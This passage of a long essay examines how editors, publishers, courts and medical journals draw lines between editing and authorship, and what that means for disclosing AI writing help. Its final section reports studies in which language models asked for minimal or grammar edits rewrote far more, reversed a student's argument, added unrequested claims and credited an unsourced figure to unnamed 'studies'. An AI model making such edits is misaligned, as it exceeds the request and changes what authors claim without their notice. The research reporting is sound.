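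Most authors can answer this test honestly because they know whether they started with their own draft. It works less well if an author starts with notes. If a doctor gives a model ten bullet points and gets back a chapter, Amazon would probably count the chapter as AI-generated because the model wrote the prose, even though the doctor supplied the claims. If the model suggests ten ideas and she writes the chapter herself, Amazon counts it as AI-assisted, so the model's substantive contribution can go undeclared.

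Amazon classes AI translations as AI-generated, but the European Commission's final guidelines exempt them from marking. The doctor's Spanish page would need a declaration to Amazon but no machine-readable mark in the EU. When Amazon introduced the declaration, it did not show it to customers.

### The "Human Authored" mark

The Authors Guild took the opposite approach in January 2025, when it launched a certification for books written by people. Authors who qualify can print a "Human Authored" mark on their books, and readers can look up the titles in a public database. The mark is voluntary, so its absence does not show that an author used AI.

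The Guild allows minor uses of AI, such as spelling and grammar checks, but a human must have written the text. The reversed page would probably qualify, because the doctor wrote it and the assistant changed only a few words. A model wrote most of the sentences on the reworded page, so that page probably would not qualify. One such page in a 300-page book might still count as minor use, but an author who had every chapter reworded could hardly claim the mark. She could still sell the book on Amazon without declaring any AI-generated text.

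The Guild relies on authors to certify their own books. An honest author's promise is good evidence of how she worked, but she cannot promise much about an edit she did not notice. The mark also has a narrower purpose than an accuracy check. Readers who buy a novel because a person wrote it care about where the sentences came from, and a guarantee that editing left the plot unchanged would not satisfy them.

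Authors may also be penalised for AI use outside the text. In November 2025 *The Guardian* reported that New Zealand's main book prize, the Ockham awards, had disqualified two works of fiction, Stephanie Johnson's *Obligate Carnivore* and Elizabeth Smither's *Angel Train*, because of AI in their cover designs. Their publisher, Quentin Wilson, said that the organisers had changed the rules on AI in August, after the designers had finished the covers.

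## Where do professional editors stop?

The EU's AI Act exempts "standard editing" without defining it, and editors have no shared definition either. But they have long experience improving other people's texts without taking them over, and their professional bodies have written rules for the cases where this matters most.

Editors commonly divide their work into proofreading, copyediting and substantive editing. Proofreading in the strict sense is a final check, which Argonne National Laboratory's *Technical Editing and the Effective Communication of Scientific Results* defines as comparing a manuscript with the typeset result. Copyediting comes earlier and corrects grammar, spelling, punctuation and inconsistencies. In an exercise that Devan Jensen adapted from Amy Einsohn's *The Copyeditor's Handbook*, a light edit turns "insures us" into "assures us". Substantive editing, also called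 structural editing, deals with content and organisation. The editor might move a section, cut a digression or ask for missing evidence.

Authors often use these words loosely. Argonne's editors frequently get requests to "proofread" manuscripts from authors who want something else, usually copyediting. Buehler (1981), in *Defining Terms in Technical Editing*, complained that even "copy editing" had no commonly understood meaning. Editors Canada (2023) acknowledged in a draft of its professional standards that editors still use a broad range of terms for their work.

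### The levels of edit

Mary Fran Buehler and Robert Van Buren developed the classic scheme for avoiding this confusion at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Their booklet, *The levels of edit, second edition*, divides editing into nine types and combines them into five levels. Level 5 is the lightest, and each heavier level includes all the work of the lighter ones. The table uses the list from a blog post, *Bringing measurability and clarity to the nine editing tasks*.

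| Level | Types of edit it adds | What the editor does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Coordination, Policy | Estimates costs, monitors production and checks the laboratory's publication rules |
| 4 | Integrity, Screening | Makes sure that parts of the report match, such as figure numbers, and that the copy is good enough to publish |
| 3 | Copy Clarification, Format | Makes the copy clear to the typesetter and sets the layout |
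| 2 | Mechanical Style, Language | Makes capitals and abbreviations consistent, and corrects grammar and spelling |
| 1 | Substantive | Reviews the coherence of the content and what the text emphasises |

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave each manuscript a level number. According to *Controlled flexibility in technical editing* (Buehler, 1977), authors, managers and editors knew from this number what work to expect, and the scheme separated normal editing tasks from extraordinary ones. It also helped managers estimate costs.

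The levels measure how much work an editor does, not how much of the result still belongs to the author. Much of the work at levels 3 to 5 barely touches the author's sentences. The hard cases fall between levels 2 and 1. An author who wants the drug sentence tightened would probably expect a language edit, but deleting "may" affects emphasis, which belongs to the substantive edit. The scheme lists what an editor should look for at each level, but a language edit can still have a substantive effect.

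Buehler expected other organisations to group the types differently, as they have, and thought it essential only that each define its terms unambiguously. In *Levels of edit*, the scheme used by NREL, a US energy laboratory, a light edit includes checking citations and compliance with the house style, while a heavy edit may "expand or remove content as needed", which is openly a substantive contribution. Affordable Learning Georgia's textbook chapter *Technical Editing* reports that experts disagree about how many levels there should be and what they should involve, and advises editors to find out which level a project needs and stick to it.

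### Editing students' work

Laboratory editors and scientists both want the best possible report. But a thesis is also an examination, so an editor who improves it too much may earn the student an undeserved degree.

The Institute of Professional Editors (IPEd), the Australian professional body, limits members who edit theses to copyediting and proofreading. Under IPEd's *Guidelines for editing research theses* (2019), they may correct grammar, remove wordiness and ambiguity, and adjust style and tone. They may not correct problems with content, substance or structure, but may point them out and offer examples or comments to guide the student. The student needs written approval from the main supervisor before hiring an editor. IPEd updated the guidelines in 2025, but Daniels, writing for the committee responsible, describes the changes as minor.

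These limits apply because the work is a thesis. IPEd's *Academic editing* lists advice on argument and structure among the services editors offer academics, but "not usually for theses". An editor could therefore advise a professor on how to reorganise an article, but should only point out to a doctoral student that the order is confusing. The stricter limits also apply to a student's article if it will later form part of a thesis.

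Canadian editors have stricter rules, which depend on the student's level. Editors Canada's *Guidelines for Ethical Editing of Undergraduate Student Texts*, revised in 2024, tell editors to flag errors but never fix them, even spelling errors. The editor also sends the finished work and the student's original to the instructor, so the instructor can see what the student did with the feedback.

The rules for editing graduate students' work are less clear. Editors Canada's *Guidelines for Ethical Editing of Graduate Student Texts*, also revised in 2024, first advise editors to lean towards flagging problems such as subject-verb agreement instead of fixing them, but a page later allow simple corrections of grammar, idiom, punctuation and spelling unless the supervisor has set other limits. Editors should not correct a student's consistent mistakes in citation style or supply missing citations,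 because the examiners are testing those skills.

Editors Canada illustrates the boundary with three sentences about a cat. An editor may correct "The cat sitted near the fire" and "The cat sat on the fire", which it considers clear errors. But the student might have meant "The cat roared by the fire", so the editor should ask the student to look up "roared" instead of changing it to "roamed". Correcting the second sentence also changes what it claims, though, and the editor can do so safely only because everyone knows that cats don't sit on fires. So the distinction depends on how sure the editor can be of the intended meaning, and an editor of a molecular biology thesis will less often be sure.

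In the UK, universities set many of the limits. An editor writing on the blog of the Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP), the UK professional body, says she flags contentious language in theses. She does not deal with structure, check facts or comment on the key arguments, because of concerns about plagiarism and collusion. She also asks students to send her their university's rules.

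Rules on editing differ. The University of Glasgow, which directs students to the CIEP's register of proofreaders, lets a proofreader help to identify errors of spelling, grammar and layout. The proofreader may not rewrite content, alter its meaning, translate it or edit it to meet a word limit, even though removing wordiness is ordinary copyediting for an Australian editor.

The University of Essex's *Proofreading policy guidance* lets proofreaders correct vocabulary, sentence structure and expression as well as grammar, according to Nigel Harwood's *What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master's essay?* (2018). They should not rewrite passages with faulty logic, substantially rearrange paragraphs or correct calculations, but they can suggest that the student talk to a tutor.

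These editors' and university rules all aim to keep the work the student's own, and several require students to acknowledge permitted language help. IPEd asks for an acknowledgement but lets editors remain anonymous unless the university wants a name. Editors Canada recommends writing the acknowledgement into the contract. Edith Cowan University in Australia requires students to give the editor's name, describe the service, and say whether the editor's academic field is similar to their own. An editor from the same field could more easily supply ideas. Students therefore often have to declare the kind of help that PLOS lets researchers leave unmentioned.

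### How editors leave decisions to the author

Editors keep the author in charge in several ways. They agree on what they will do before they start. For student work, Editors Canada provides a permission form that the student, the editor and the supervisor or instructor all sign, and recommends a contract based on the same limits. Many supervisors don't know editing terms, so Editors Canada advises editors to explain each task in plain language. One experienced thesis editor's rule for stylistic editing is to reorganise sentences using only the author's own words.

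An editor may keep a style sheet, a list of decisions on recurring points such as spelling, hyphens and technical terms. The author can then overrule a decision once, on the list, instead of at every occurrence in the text. If a medical author uses "relapse" and "recurrence" for different events, an entry on the list can also stop the editor from treating them as synonyms and changing the meaning.

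Tracked changes show the author every word the editor added or deleted. IPEd recommends editing theses as Word documents for this reason, and Essex's guidance notes that the author can accept or reject each change. But the same software makes it easy to accept them all. Edith Cowan asks for electronic edits as a PDF, so that students can't accept suggestions without thinking about what they imply. The University of Leeds' *Postgraduate research proof-reading policy and guidance* asks proofreaders to write comments instead of tracking changes, so the student has to make each correction.

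When an editor isn't sure what the author meant, the best option is an author query, which asks the author instead of changing the text. For example, "Patients who took the drug rarely relapsed" could mean that relapse was uncommon among patients on the drug, or that patients relapsed if they took it only occasionally. An editor could change it to "Relapse was rare among patients who took the drug," which is clear, grammatical and probably right. But if the author was describing patients who missed doses, the paper now reports a benefit that the author never claimed.

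An editor who queries an ambiguous sentence, such as "Patients who took the drug rarely relapsed", leaves it unchanged and writes in the margin, "Does 'rarely' refer to taking the drug or to relapsing?" The author has to answer before the editor can clarify the sentence. If the editor makes a tracked change instead, the author might approve it as a matter of style without noticing that the editor has chosen between two claims.

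For a student's text, even this question may give too much help because it offers the possible answers. Editors Canada prefers "Please clarify this sentence" to "Do you mean X = Y?", so that the student has to find both the problem and the solution. IPEd, however, counts removing ambiguity as copyediting, which seems to let the editor make the change and track it.

### Fourteen proofreaders and one essay

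Harwood gave 14 proofreaders at a UK university the same master's essay to see what they would do in practice. A Chinese student had written it for a course on teaching English, and it had barely passed. It discussed whether correcting students' errors improves their writing. Harwood told the proofreaders they could skip 676 of its 2,511 words. He asked them to work as they normally would while explaining their decisions aloud, and interviewed them afterwards.

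The proofreaders made between 113 and 472 interventions each. They differed even more in how much they changed the text, because Harwood also counted comments and queries as interventions. The proofreader with the fewest, whom Harwood calls Moira, changed the text directly only 29 times. Her other 84 interventions marked problems for the student to solve, mostly with abbreviations such as "WW" for "wrong word". Jackie, who had the most, made 472 direct changes and asked no questions. She made about one change for every four words she read, and about 16 times as many changes as Moira.

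Jackie changed more than errors. She replaced "So" with "Therefore" partly because it seemed stronger, and described asking herself, "How would I express this?" In one confusing sentence, the student had written that error correction "became a novel aspect with enormous influence in academic writing". Jackie changed this to "it became clear that error correction had an enormous influence on academic writing". Her version reads much better, but it drops the mention of novelty and adds the claim that the influence had become clear. Another proofreader, Helena, only underlined the sentence because she thought it unethical to do the student's work.

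Some proofreaders also dealt with the argument. Ana told the student to describe her teaching context, to define terms and to "support your view with more arguments". Harwood considers such interventions an ethical concern. But Ana made these suggestions in comments and left the student to act on them, which is roughly what IPEd allows. She went too far if suggesting changes to content counts as helping with it, but not if only rewriting does.

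The errors are harder to excuse. The student had correctly distinguished selective feedback, which covers only the most serious and frequent errors, from comprehensive feedback. Adrian's rewrite described selective feedback as comprehensive. Andy's omitted comprehensive feedback and, a few lines later, indirect feedback, in which students correct their own errors. An examiner reading either version could conclude that the student had misunderstood the research. Linda, a native speaker, replaced "the experiments these experts employed" with "the experiments these experts have under", which makes no sense.

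These results come from one weak essay, and the proofreaders could not contact its writer. Andy said he would normally have followed his first pass with a long meeting to find out what she meant. Most of the group were not professional editors. Many were PhD students earning extra money or helping friends, and only Jackie had formal training in proofreading. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the help students actually get than of the skill of trained editors. But an earlier study by Rebuck (2014), which Harwood describes, found similar problems among 11 proofreaders working on extracts from master's dissertations. One changed "wage costs" to "wages", and another made only four interventions, all wrong.

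Professional editors seem to agree more, though not completely. Harwood summarises a survey by Kruger and Bevan-Dye (2010) of members of two South African professional associations. Most accepted the majority of copyediting and stylistic tasks for student work, and rejected most structural and content editing. They disagreed about rewriting passages to improve style, reordering sentences and paragraphs, and deleting irrelevant content. So they mostly agreed about light corrections and new content but disagreed about heavy rewording, where the publishers' rules on AI also differ.

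### Research articles by non-native authors

Editors of research articles can go further, because journals assess whether the findings are sound, not how well the author writes English. The material is also more specialised, so these editors are more likely to misunderstand it.

Several studies that Harwood reviews suggest that conversation is an important part of such editing. Flowerdew and Wang (2016) studied an editor's revisions to articles published in international journals and reported Skype discussions with authors lasting three to six hours. When Willey and Tanimoto (2012) compared how English teachers and medical professionals revised a medical abstract, they needed a separate category for places where the reviser had to ask about a technical term or the intended meaning. Harwood cites their study as evidence that people understand editing very differently and that revisers sometimes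 make inappropriate changes.

Not everyone who revises an article has time for such conversations. Li (2012) studied a biochemistry professor who rewrote sentences that junior researchers had copied from other papers. The professor had no time to trace the sources and explained, "I just rebuild them." Rewording removes the copied phrasing, but the content may still come from a source the professor never identified. An edit that looks like polishing can therefore hide a problem that a query would have revealed.

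### Can a contract replace a boundary?

An editor might reply that the profession doesn't need to agree on a boundary. If a scientist asks for a heavy edit, and her editor lists the tasks in a contract, tracks every change and queries every doubtful sentence, it hardly matters whether other editors would call the work copyediting. At JPL, Buehler likewise cared more about clear definitions within each organisation than about everyone using the same ones.

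This answer works well for the author and the editor, but less well for examiners and readers, who are not part of their agreement. Lines (2016), a former thesis editor whose study Harwood also describes, wrote to 50 proofreading services posing as a Saudi PhD student. She asked whether they would help if her ideas, argument or information were wrong, and 44 were willing. In each of those cases, the student and the proofreader would have agreed on the service, but the university would have been deceived.

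A supervisor's signature helps with this problem because it gives the university a say. But Editors Canada notes that some supervisors are more lenient than others, particularly with students who are not native speakers. Two students on the same course could therefore have permission for very different amounts of help.

Disclosure also depends on shared definitions. An examiner learns little from a note that an editor "proofread" a thesis if the editor could have been either Moira or Jackie. Edith Cowan tries to solve this by having students describe the service using the terms in IPEd's published standards. The University of Canterbury's *Thesis Proofreading and Editing Guidelines* (2025), from New Zealand, cover both human editors and AI tools, so the same question arises about what a student means by saying that a tool "proofread" the thesis.

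Queries also fail when an editor doesn't notice that a sentence is unclear or that a change might alter its meaning, and no contract can prevent this. Adrian's rewrite merged two kinds of feedback that the student had kept apart. A rule requiring him to query every change of meaning would probably not have saved the distinction, because he would first have had to notice it.

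## When may one person write what another signs?

In ghostwriting, one person writes a text and another presents it under their own name. A student who submits an essay that a proofreader largely wrote has deceived the university, but most people think a president can read out a staff member's speech without deceiving anyone. The amount of help can't explain why people judge the two cases so differently, since the staff member may have written every word of the speech.

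A hospital director might ask her press officer to write a speech for a colleague's retirement, an article about a clinical trial she led, and an essay for a degree she is taking part-time. Each time, she tells him what she wants to say, he writes it, and she reads and approves the result. Most people would accept the speech without comment, expect the article to mention him, and call the essay cheating.

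### What the audience takes a signature to guarantee

Each audience relies on the director's name for something different. The guests at the retirement party want to know that she means the kind things she says, and she can make sure of this by reading the draft and agreeing with it. The examiners want evidence that she can reason and write, and agreeing with a draft doesn't show that she can. Readers of the article want to know who did the research, who will answer for it, and whether anyone with a stake in the result helped to write it.

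An executive's letter to shareholders is similar to the speech. It commits the person who signs it, and shareholders would gain little from knowing who chose the words. Brandt (2014) describes millions of Americans who spend at least half their working day writing, and much office writing likewise goes out under the name of a manager or an employer.

Celebrity memoirs are harder to judge. Many readers assume that a professional wrote the book from the celebrity's memories, but some don't know this and may admire the celebrity for someone else's prose. Some critics consider all ghostwriting deceitful, partly because the people involved keep so quiet about it. That seems too strong for a president's speech, because listeners expect presidents to use speechwriters and so aren't misled. The criticism is more persuasive when a memoir's publisher would prefer that readers not ask who wrote it.

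A rough test is whether the audience would mind finding out. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had people publish online postcards written by GPT-3, an early language model. Some participants opposed compulsory labels because recipients would think less of the card, and one expected people to take offence that the sender hadn't bothered to write. But a recipient who would think less of the card was relying on the sender's effort as well as the sender's agreement with the words, so the participants' reason for not labelling it is also the recipient's reason for wanting to know.

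The public's views on AI don't fully fit this account. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people short descriptions of AI-assisted writing and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the help. Some texts were for evaluating the writer, such as a job applicant's cover letter, while others were for teaching or entertainment. The purpose of the text had no main effect on people's answers, although disclosure should matter most for the cover letter if people care mainly about what a signature guarantees.

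How the writer had used the AI mattered more. People thought disclosure more necessary if the writer could not have replaced the AI's contribution or had copied much of its text directly into the final version. The cases were hypothetical, and cover letters, tutorials and stories lack the settled ghostwriting tradition of political speeches. Still, readers may want to know about AI help even where they would not ask about a human helper.

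### Medical papers

Medicine has detailed rules on who counts as an author, and a well-documented case of misattributed authorship. Lawsuits over rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, revealed documents written mostly between 1996 and 2004. They showed that in some cases Merck employees or medical publishing companies prepared a manuscript, and Merck then recruited academics to appear as its authors. An academic who lends their name in this way is a guest author, and a writer who is wrongly left off the author list is a ghost author.

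The main victims were readers. A doctor who saw a professor's name on a review of the drug would assume an independent expert had weighed the evidence. The hired writers lost public credit, but had presumably accepted that as part of the job.

The medical editors' committee sets out who counts as an author in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must meet all four of these criteria:

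1. They made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that any questions about its accuracy or integrity get a proper investigation.

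Because of the "or" in the second criterion, the hospital director can be an author without having written a sentence, if she led the trial and reviewed the draft critically. Her press officer, who had no part in the research, is not an author even if he wrote the whole draft. Medicine therefore allows one person to write what another signs, as long as the writer's role is disclosed.

People who meet only some of the authorship criteria should appear in the acknowledgements. The ICMJE says that writing assistance, technical editing, language editing and proofreading don't earn authorship on their own. The acknowledgement should specify what each person did, and editors should require authors to get written permission from everyone named, because readers may assume that anyone thanked in a paper endorses its conclusions. The American Medical Writers Association's *ICMJE Authorship Guidelines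 and Acknowledging Non-author Contributions* says that these kinds of help require acknowledgement. A professional writer can therefore work openly on a drug company's paper.

The ICMJE's list of people to acknowledge includes even proofreaders, so it doesn't exempt copyediting. Its rule that authors should report grammar correction by AI is therefore no stricter than its rule for people, although many journals ignore such help from both. The ICMJE asks authors to report AI writing assistance in the acknowledgements, as they would a person's.

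A human helper who goes beyond wording can become an author. If the press officer studies the trial data and persuades the director that the drug works only in younger patients, he has contributed to the interpretation. If that contribution is substantial, the ICMJE says he should get the chance to review the draft and approve the final version, so that he can qualify as an author. A language model that suggests the same interpretation can't become an author, because it can't be accountable for the work. The director has to either adopt the interpretation and answer for it herself or leave it out.

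### Court papers

American lawyers have argued for decades about whether they may write court documents for people who represent themselves, known as pro se litigants. The litigant signs and files the document, and the judge may never learn that a lawyer wrote it. This matters because courts read pro se filings generously. In 1972 the US Supreme Court said it held them to "less stringent standards" than documents drafted by lawyers. A judge who sees no lawyer's signature therefore has reason to make allowances, even when a lawyer wrote the document.

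The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for lawyers, originally opposed hiding a lawyer's help from the court. The Tennessee Board of Professional Responsibility's *2007-F-153* (2007), an opinion the board later vacated, quotes the ABA's 1978 view that "extensive undisclosed participation" was improper if it let a litigant falsely appear to have no substantial professional help. The court had to know that a lawyer had helped, but the lawyer could remain anonymous.

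The American Bar Association's *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (Formal Opinion 07-446, 2007) reversed this position. The association concluded that the hidden help is not *material*, meaning that concealing it is not fraudulent or otherwise dishonest. It reasoned that if the lawyer's work is good, the judge will recognise that a lawyer helped and have no reason to be lenient, and that bad work gives the litigant no unfair advantage. The lawyer hasn't lied either, because a lawyer who doesn't sign the document makes no statement to the court. The opinion applies only where no law or court rule requires disclosure.

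Bodies that disagree with the association often make disclosure depend on how much the lawyer did. New York Legal Ethics' *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering* describes a 1987 opinion in which New York City's bar association warned that silence could be misrepresentation if the help was "active and substantial". The city's bar proposed marking such documents "Prepared by Counsel". A 1988 Virginia opinion counted drafting court documents as active or substantial help. Alaska's 1993 opinion required disclosure unless the lawyer had only helped someone fill in forms designed for people without lawyers. That exception is the closest any of these opinions comes to exempting copyediting.

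Judges have often been less forgiving than the ABA. Slomowitz (2014) reports that courts which acknowledge ghostwriting disapprove of it, partly because lawyers owe the court candour. According to a document from the Utah State Courts, one trial court dismissed Carolyn Walker's malpractice suit against her eye surgeon after learning that a lawyer had helped her prepare it. She had signed as an unrepresented party, and the dismissal was with prejudice, so she could not file the suit again. Federal appeals courts have disagreed with each other. The Tenth Circuit treated ghostwriting as misconduct in 2001, while the Second Circuit later declined to discipline a New York lawyer, Fengling Liu, for it.

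Secrecy is easier to justify here than in the Merck case. The North Carolina State Bar allows undisclosed help unless a law or court order requires disclosure, citing lawyers' duty to assist people who can't afford them. A lawyer who must be named may worry about having to take on the whole case. But a court can protect limited help without keeping it secret. A rule comment quoted in *Ghostwriting Controversy* lets the lawyer leave the document unsigned if it carries the words "Prepared with the assistance of counsel".

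The 2007 opinion also relies on a judge being able to recognise expert help from a well-written document. Language models have weakened that inference, because someone with no lawyer can now file fluent, professional-looking pages in which the law is wrong. A judge who took the fluency as a sign of a lawyer would withdraw the usual leniency from a person who still needs it, so disclosing the AI help could benefit the litigant.

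### What carries over to AI

We name human helpers partly to be fair to them, and this reason doesn't apply to a model. When Draxler and colleagues asked whether people should have to credit a human ghostwriter, one participant answered, "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?" Participants who saw no need to credit the AI often called it a tool, and one pointed out that nobody marks a document as written in Word.

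Ordinary judgements about credit only partly follow this pattern. He and colleagues asked knowledge workers at one large technology company to choose how much credit to give a helper, on a scale from none (−3), through an acknowledgement, to sole authorship (+3). The table gives the average score and the level of credit it matches.

| Kind of help | Credit for an AI system | Credit for a colleague |
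|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | None (−2.74) | Acknowledgement (−2.15) |
| Improving readability and clarity | Acknowledgement (−2.04) | Acknowledgement (−1.63) |
| Revising tone and style | Acknowledgement (−1.83) | Secondary author (−1.45) |
| Adding new ideas | Secondary author (−1.03) | Secondary author (−0.79) |
| Turning notes and ideas into cohesive writing | Equal author (−0.04) | Equal author (0.17) |

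Participants gave more credit for content than for form overall, but they would still acknowledge an AI system for making a text clearer, which PLOS lets authors leave unmentioned. They also gave more credit for turning someone's notes into prose than for adding new ideas. Under the ICMJE's criteria, by contrast, a person who only wrote up the notes would not be an author. The differences between AI and human helpers were clear for grammar, clarity and tone, but not statistically significant for new ideas or for writing up notes.

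*Can ChatGPT be an author?* (2024) found that participants judged a human author's responsibility by how much help the author had received, regardless of whether it came from a person or an AI. But they thought it more important to disclose help from a human.

This finding suggests a serious argument for a weaker duty to disclose AI. If the hospital director hides her press officer's work on the trial article, he loses credit, investigators won't know to question him, and readers don't learn that someone paid to make the hospital look good wrote the paper. A language model has no career to advance and usually no stake in whether a drug succeeds. The director is responsible for every sentence whether or not she mentions the model. If she has checked them all, readers wouldn't learn from a note about the model whom to blame or how good the evidence is, so she has no more reason to name it than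 to name her word processor.

Experiments support the claim that responsibility stays with the person. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had either written the post by hand or generated it with a language model, and the post turned out to be either helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

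When Robin used a standard model, participants gave about 25 points less credit in the United States, 19 less in the United Kingdom and 12 less in China. (A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore.) But people apparently don't accept AI use as an excuse. American and Chinese participants blamed Robin about as much with the model as without it, and British participants blamed Robin about 11 points more.

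But the rules on research and coursework were never mainly about fairness to the helper. A student who buys an essay from a willing ghostwriter wrongs the examiners and the other students, not the ghostwriter. Merck's readers would have been misled even if every hired writer had been happy to do it. These duties are therefore just as strong when the helper has no interests to protect.

A model's lack of accountability can even strengthen the case for disclosure. A medical writer who notices that a conclusion goes further than the data can query it, refuse to write it, or later explain to an investigator what happened. When a model writes the text, the author's check may be the only safeguard. The argument for silence depends on the author having checked everything, but readers can't see whether she did, and Robin only skimmed. If the model dropped "may" from the finding and Robin missed it,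 nobody decided to make the stronger claim.

This reply doesn't justify declaring every use. It has little force for the retirement speech, where the guests need only the director's agreement, and the argument for silence seems right there. For the degree essay, disclosure isn't enough, because it doesn't show the examiners what she can do. The reply is strongest for the trial article, where readers depend on claims that a rewrite could alter. Even there, readers learn from a disclosure only that the rewrite may have introduced errors, not whether she caught them.

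Writers' sense of authorship is a poor guide to what they should declare. In the first postcard experiment, the 30 participants tended to say that the AI-written cards belonged to the AI. But when they filled in the author field, only six or seven named it, depending on whether they had edited the text, chosen between versions or just received it. In the second experiment, 96 people each received one card supposedly by an AI and one supposedly by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, although GPT-3 had written both. They picked authors from a list, and 71 named the AI while 79 named Sasha. Their sense that a text belonged to them correlated only weakly with whether they named the helper, at about 0.25 in both cases.

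Fang and colleagues found that when a writer let the AI take the lead instead of deliberately steering it, readers thought disclosure was more necessary, but writers thought it was less necessary. A rule that leaves disclosure to the writer's judgement is therefore likely to fail in some of the cases that concern readers most.

Models that imitate a particular writer make this harder. Earp and colleagues found that when Robin used a model trained on Robin's own earlier posts, participants did not give Robin significantly less credit than for writing by hand. They may have felt that the earlier work had earned Robin that credit. Such a model could make the trial article sound more like the director, and she might then feel less need to mention using it. But her readers would still depend on her noticing a missing "may", and she might find that harder to spot in a sentence that sounds like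 her own.

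## How much does meaning change when a language model edits a text?

How much the hospital director should worry about a missing "may" depends on how often language models remove one. Several studies from 2026 found that models asked to edit a text often change more than the user requested. It is harder to say how many of these changes affect meaning.

### Eighty-six student essays

Abdulhai and colleagues compared language models' revisions of essays with the writers' own revisions. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after receiving an expert's comments on it.

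GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku revised the first drafts. The researchers gave them five instructions, asking for a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, an expansion, or a complete essay that continued from the first paragraph. They tried the instructions with and without the expert's comments.

To measure changes in vocabulary, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares how often each word appears in two texts. If P and Q are the word frequencies in the two texts, and M is the average of P and Q, then

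JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much word frequencies differ between two texts. It is 0 when both texts use the same words equally often, and it rises as their vocabularies diverge. The students' own revisions clustered around 0.2 to 0.3, while the models' "minimal" edits, made with the expert's comments, averaged between 0.57 and 0.62.

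In minimal edits, the models also used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, while the students typically changed the frequency of each word type by less than 5%. An essay with fewer words such as "I" and "my" reads less like a personal account.

In one of the grammar edits, Claude reversed a student's comparison, even though the sentence had no grammatical error. The student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready", so the reason now contradicts the conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a claim that tension over the new cars would last until production costs fell.

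### What the essay comparison measures

The "minimal" instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which is a request for new wording at the same length, not a minimal edit. Claude's vocabulary shifted more under this instruction than under the general one, where the average shift was 0.476. The figures for minimal edits therefore describe rewriting, and an author who asks for light corrections should expect smaller changes.

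Abdulhai and colleagues report that grammar edits significantly altered the meaning, but for those edits the model had the expert's comments on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as the instruction to edit for grammar. A model that follows both will change the content.

The appendix also gives results without the comments. It measures change with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. In one embedding system, grammar edits without comments moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013. With comments, the shift was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. In a second system, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits without comments moved the essays by 0.051, compared with 0.240 for its minimal edits. So the comments seem to account for most of the drift in the grammar edits, and a plain request for grammar edits is much safer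 than the paper's summary suggests.

It is not completely safe, though, because embeddings capture meaning only roughly. They respond to style as well as to claims, and removing a single "not" may barely change them. For example, in one essay in the appendix, a student describes a car accident, weighs the arguments about self-driving cars, and ends up wary of them and unwilling to buy one. The student's revision added a firm thesis against popularising the cars, with new arguments about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. This changed the essay's argument considerably, but most of the original sentences survived, and the embeddings generally showed small shifts for human revisions.

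GPT-5 mini's grammar edit of the same essay kept the student's position but went beyond grammar. It reworded many sentences and changed the student's prediction that self-driving cars "would be electric" into a condition, "if self-driving cars are electric".

The model's general revision changed much more. It added impaired judgement and a lapse of attention as causes of the accident, although the student had mentioned only a windy, slippery road. It attributed the student's unsourced statistic to unnamed "studies". It also added a statement of support for the "continued development" of self-driving technology, while the student's own revision had moved in the opposite direction. Students are free to change their own arguments, but if an assistant does it for them, they may end up defending a view they don't hold.

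### A trial with 100 writers

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use as they liked.

The researchers then classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who wrote most of the text themselves or didn't use the model at all, and the other 27 as heavy users. Abdulhai and colleagues say they did this before analysing the results, using the chat transcripts, the finished essays and the writers' own estimates.

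The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. For example, if 30% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without AI did, but were about as satisfied with them. Light users' ratings were similar to those of people without AI.

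The researchers randomised access to the model but not how heavily people used it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure leaves out the light users. Some of the neutrality was also deliberate. One writer in the appendix asked the model for an objective view, then a subjective one, and then a passage that did justice to both.

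The trial is therefore better evidence about drafting with AI than about polishing. Its most useful result for editing may be that some light users asked the model for feedback on their drafts and kept their own arguments.

The paper also compares about 9,000 peer reviews written by people with 9,000 that detection software classed as AI-generated, all from the same machine learning conference. The human reviews more often discussed a paper's clarity, and the generated ones more often discussed whether others could reproduce the work. But the software classed the second group as generated, not edited, so the comparison is also weak evidence about polishing.

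### Correcting more than the errors

Researchers who build grammar checkers call unnecessary changes over-correction. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes the goal of minimal editing as correcting only what is clearly wrong, without making the text more fluent. The standard tests in this field penalise a wrong change more than a missed error. They combine two measures:

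F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

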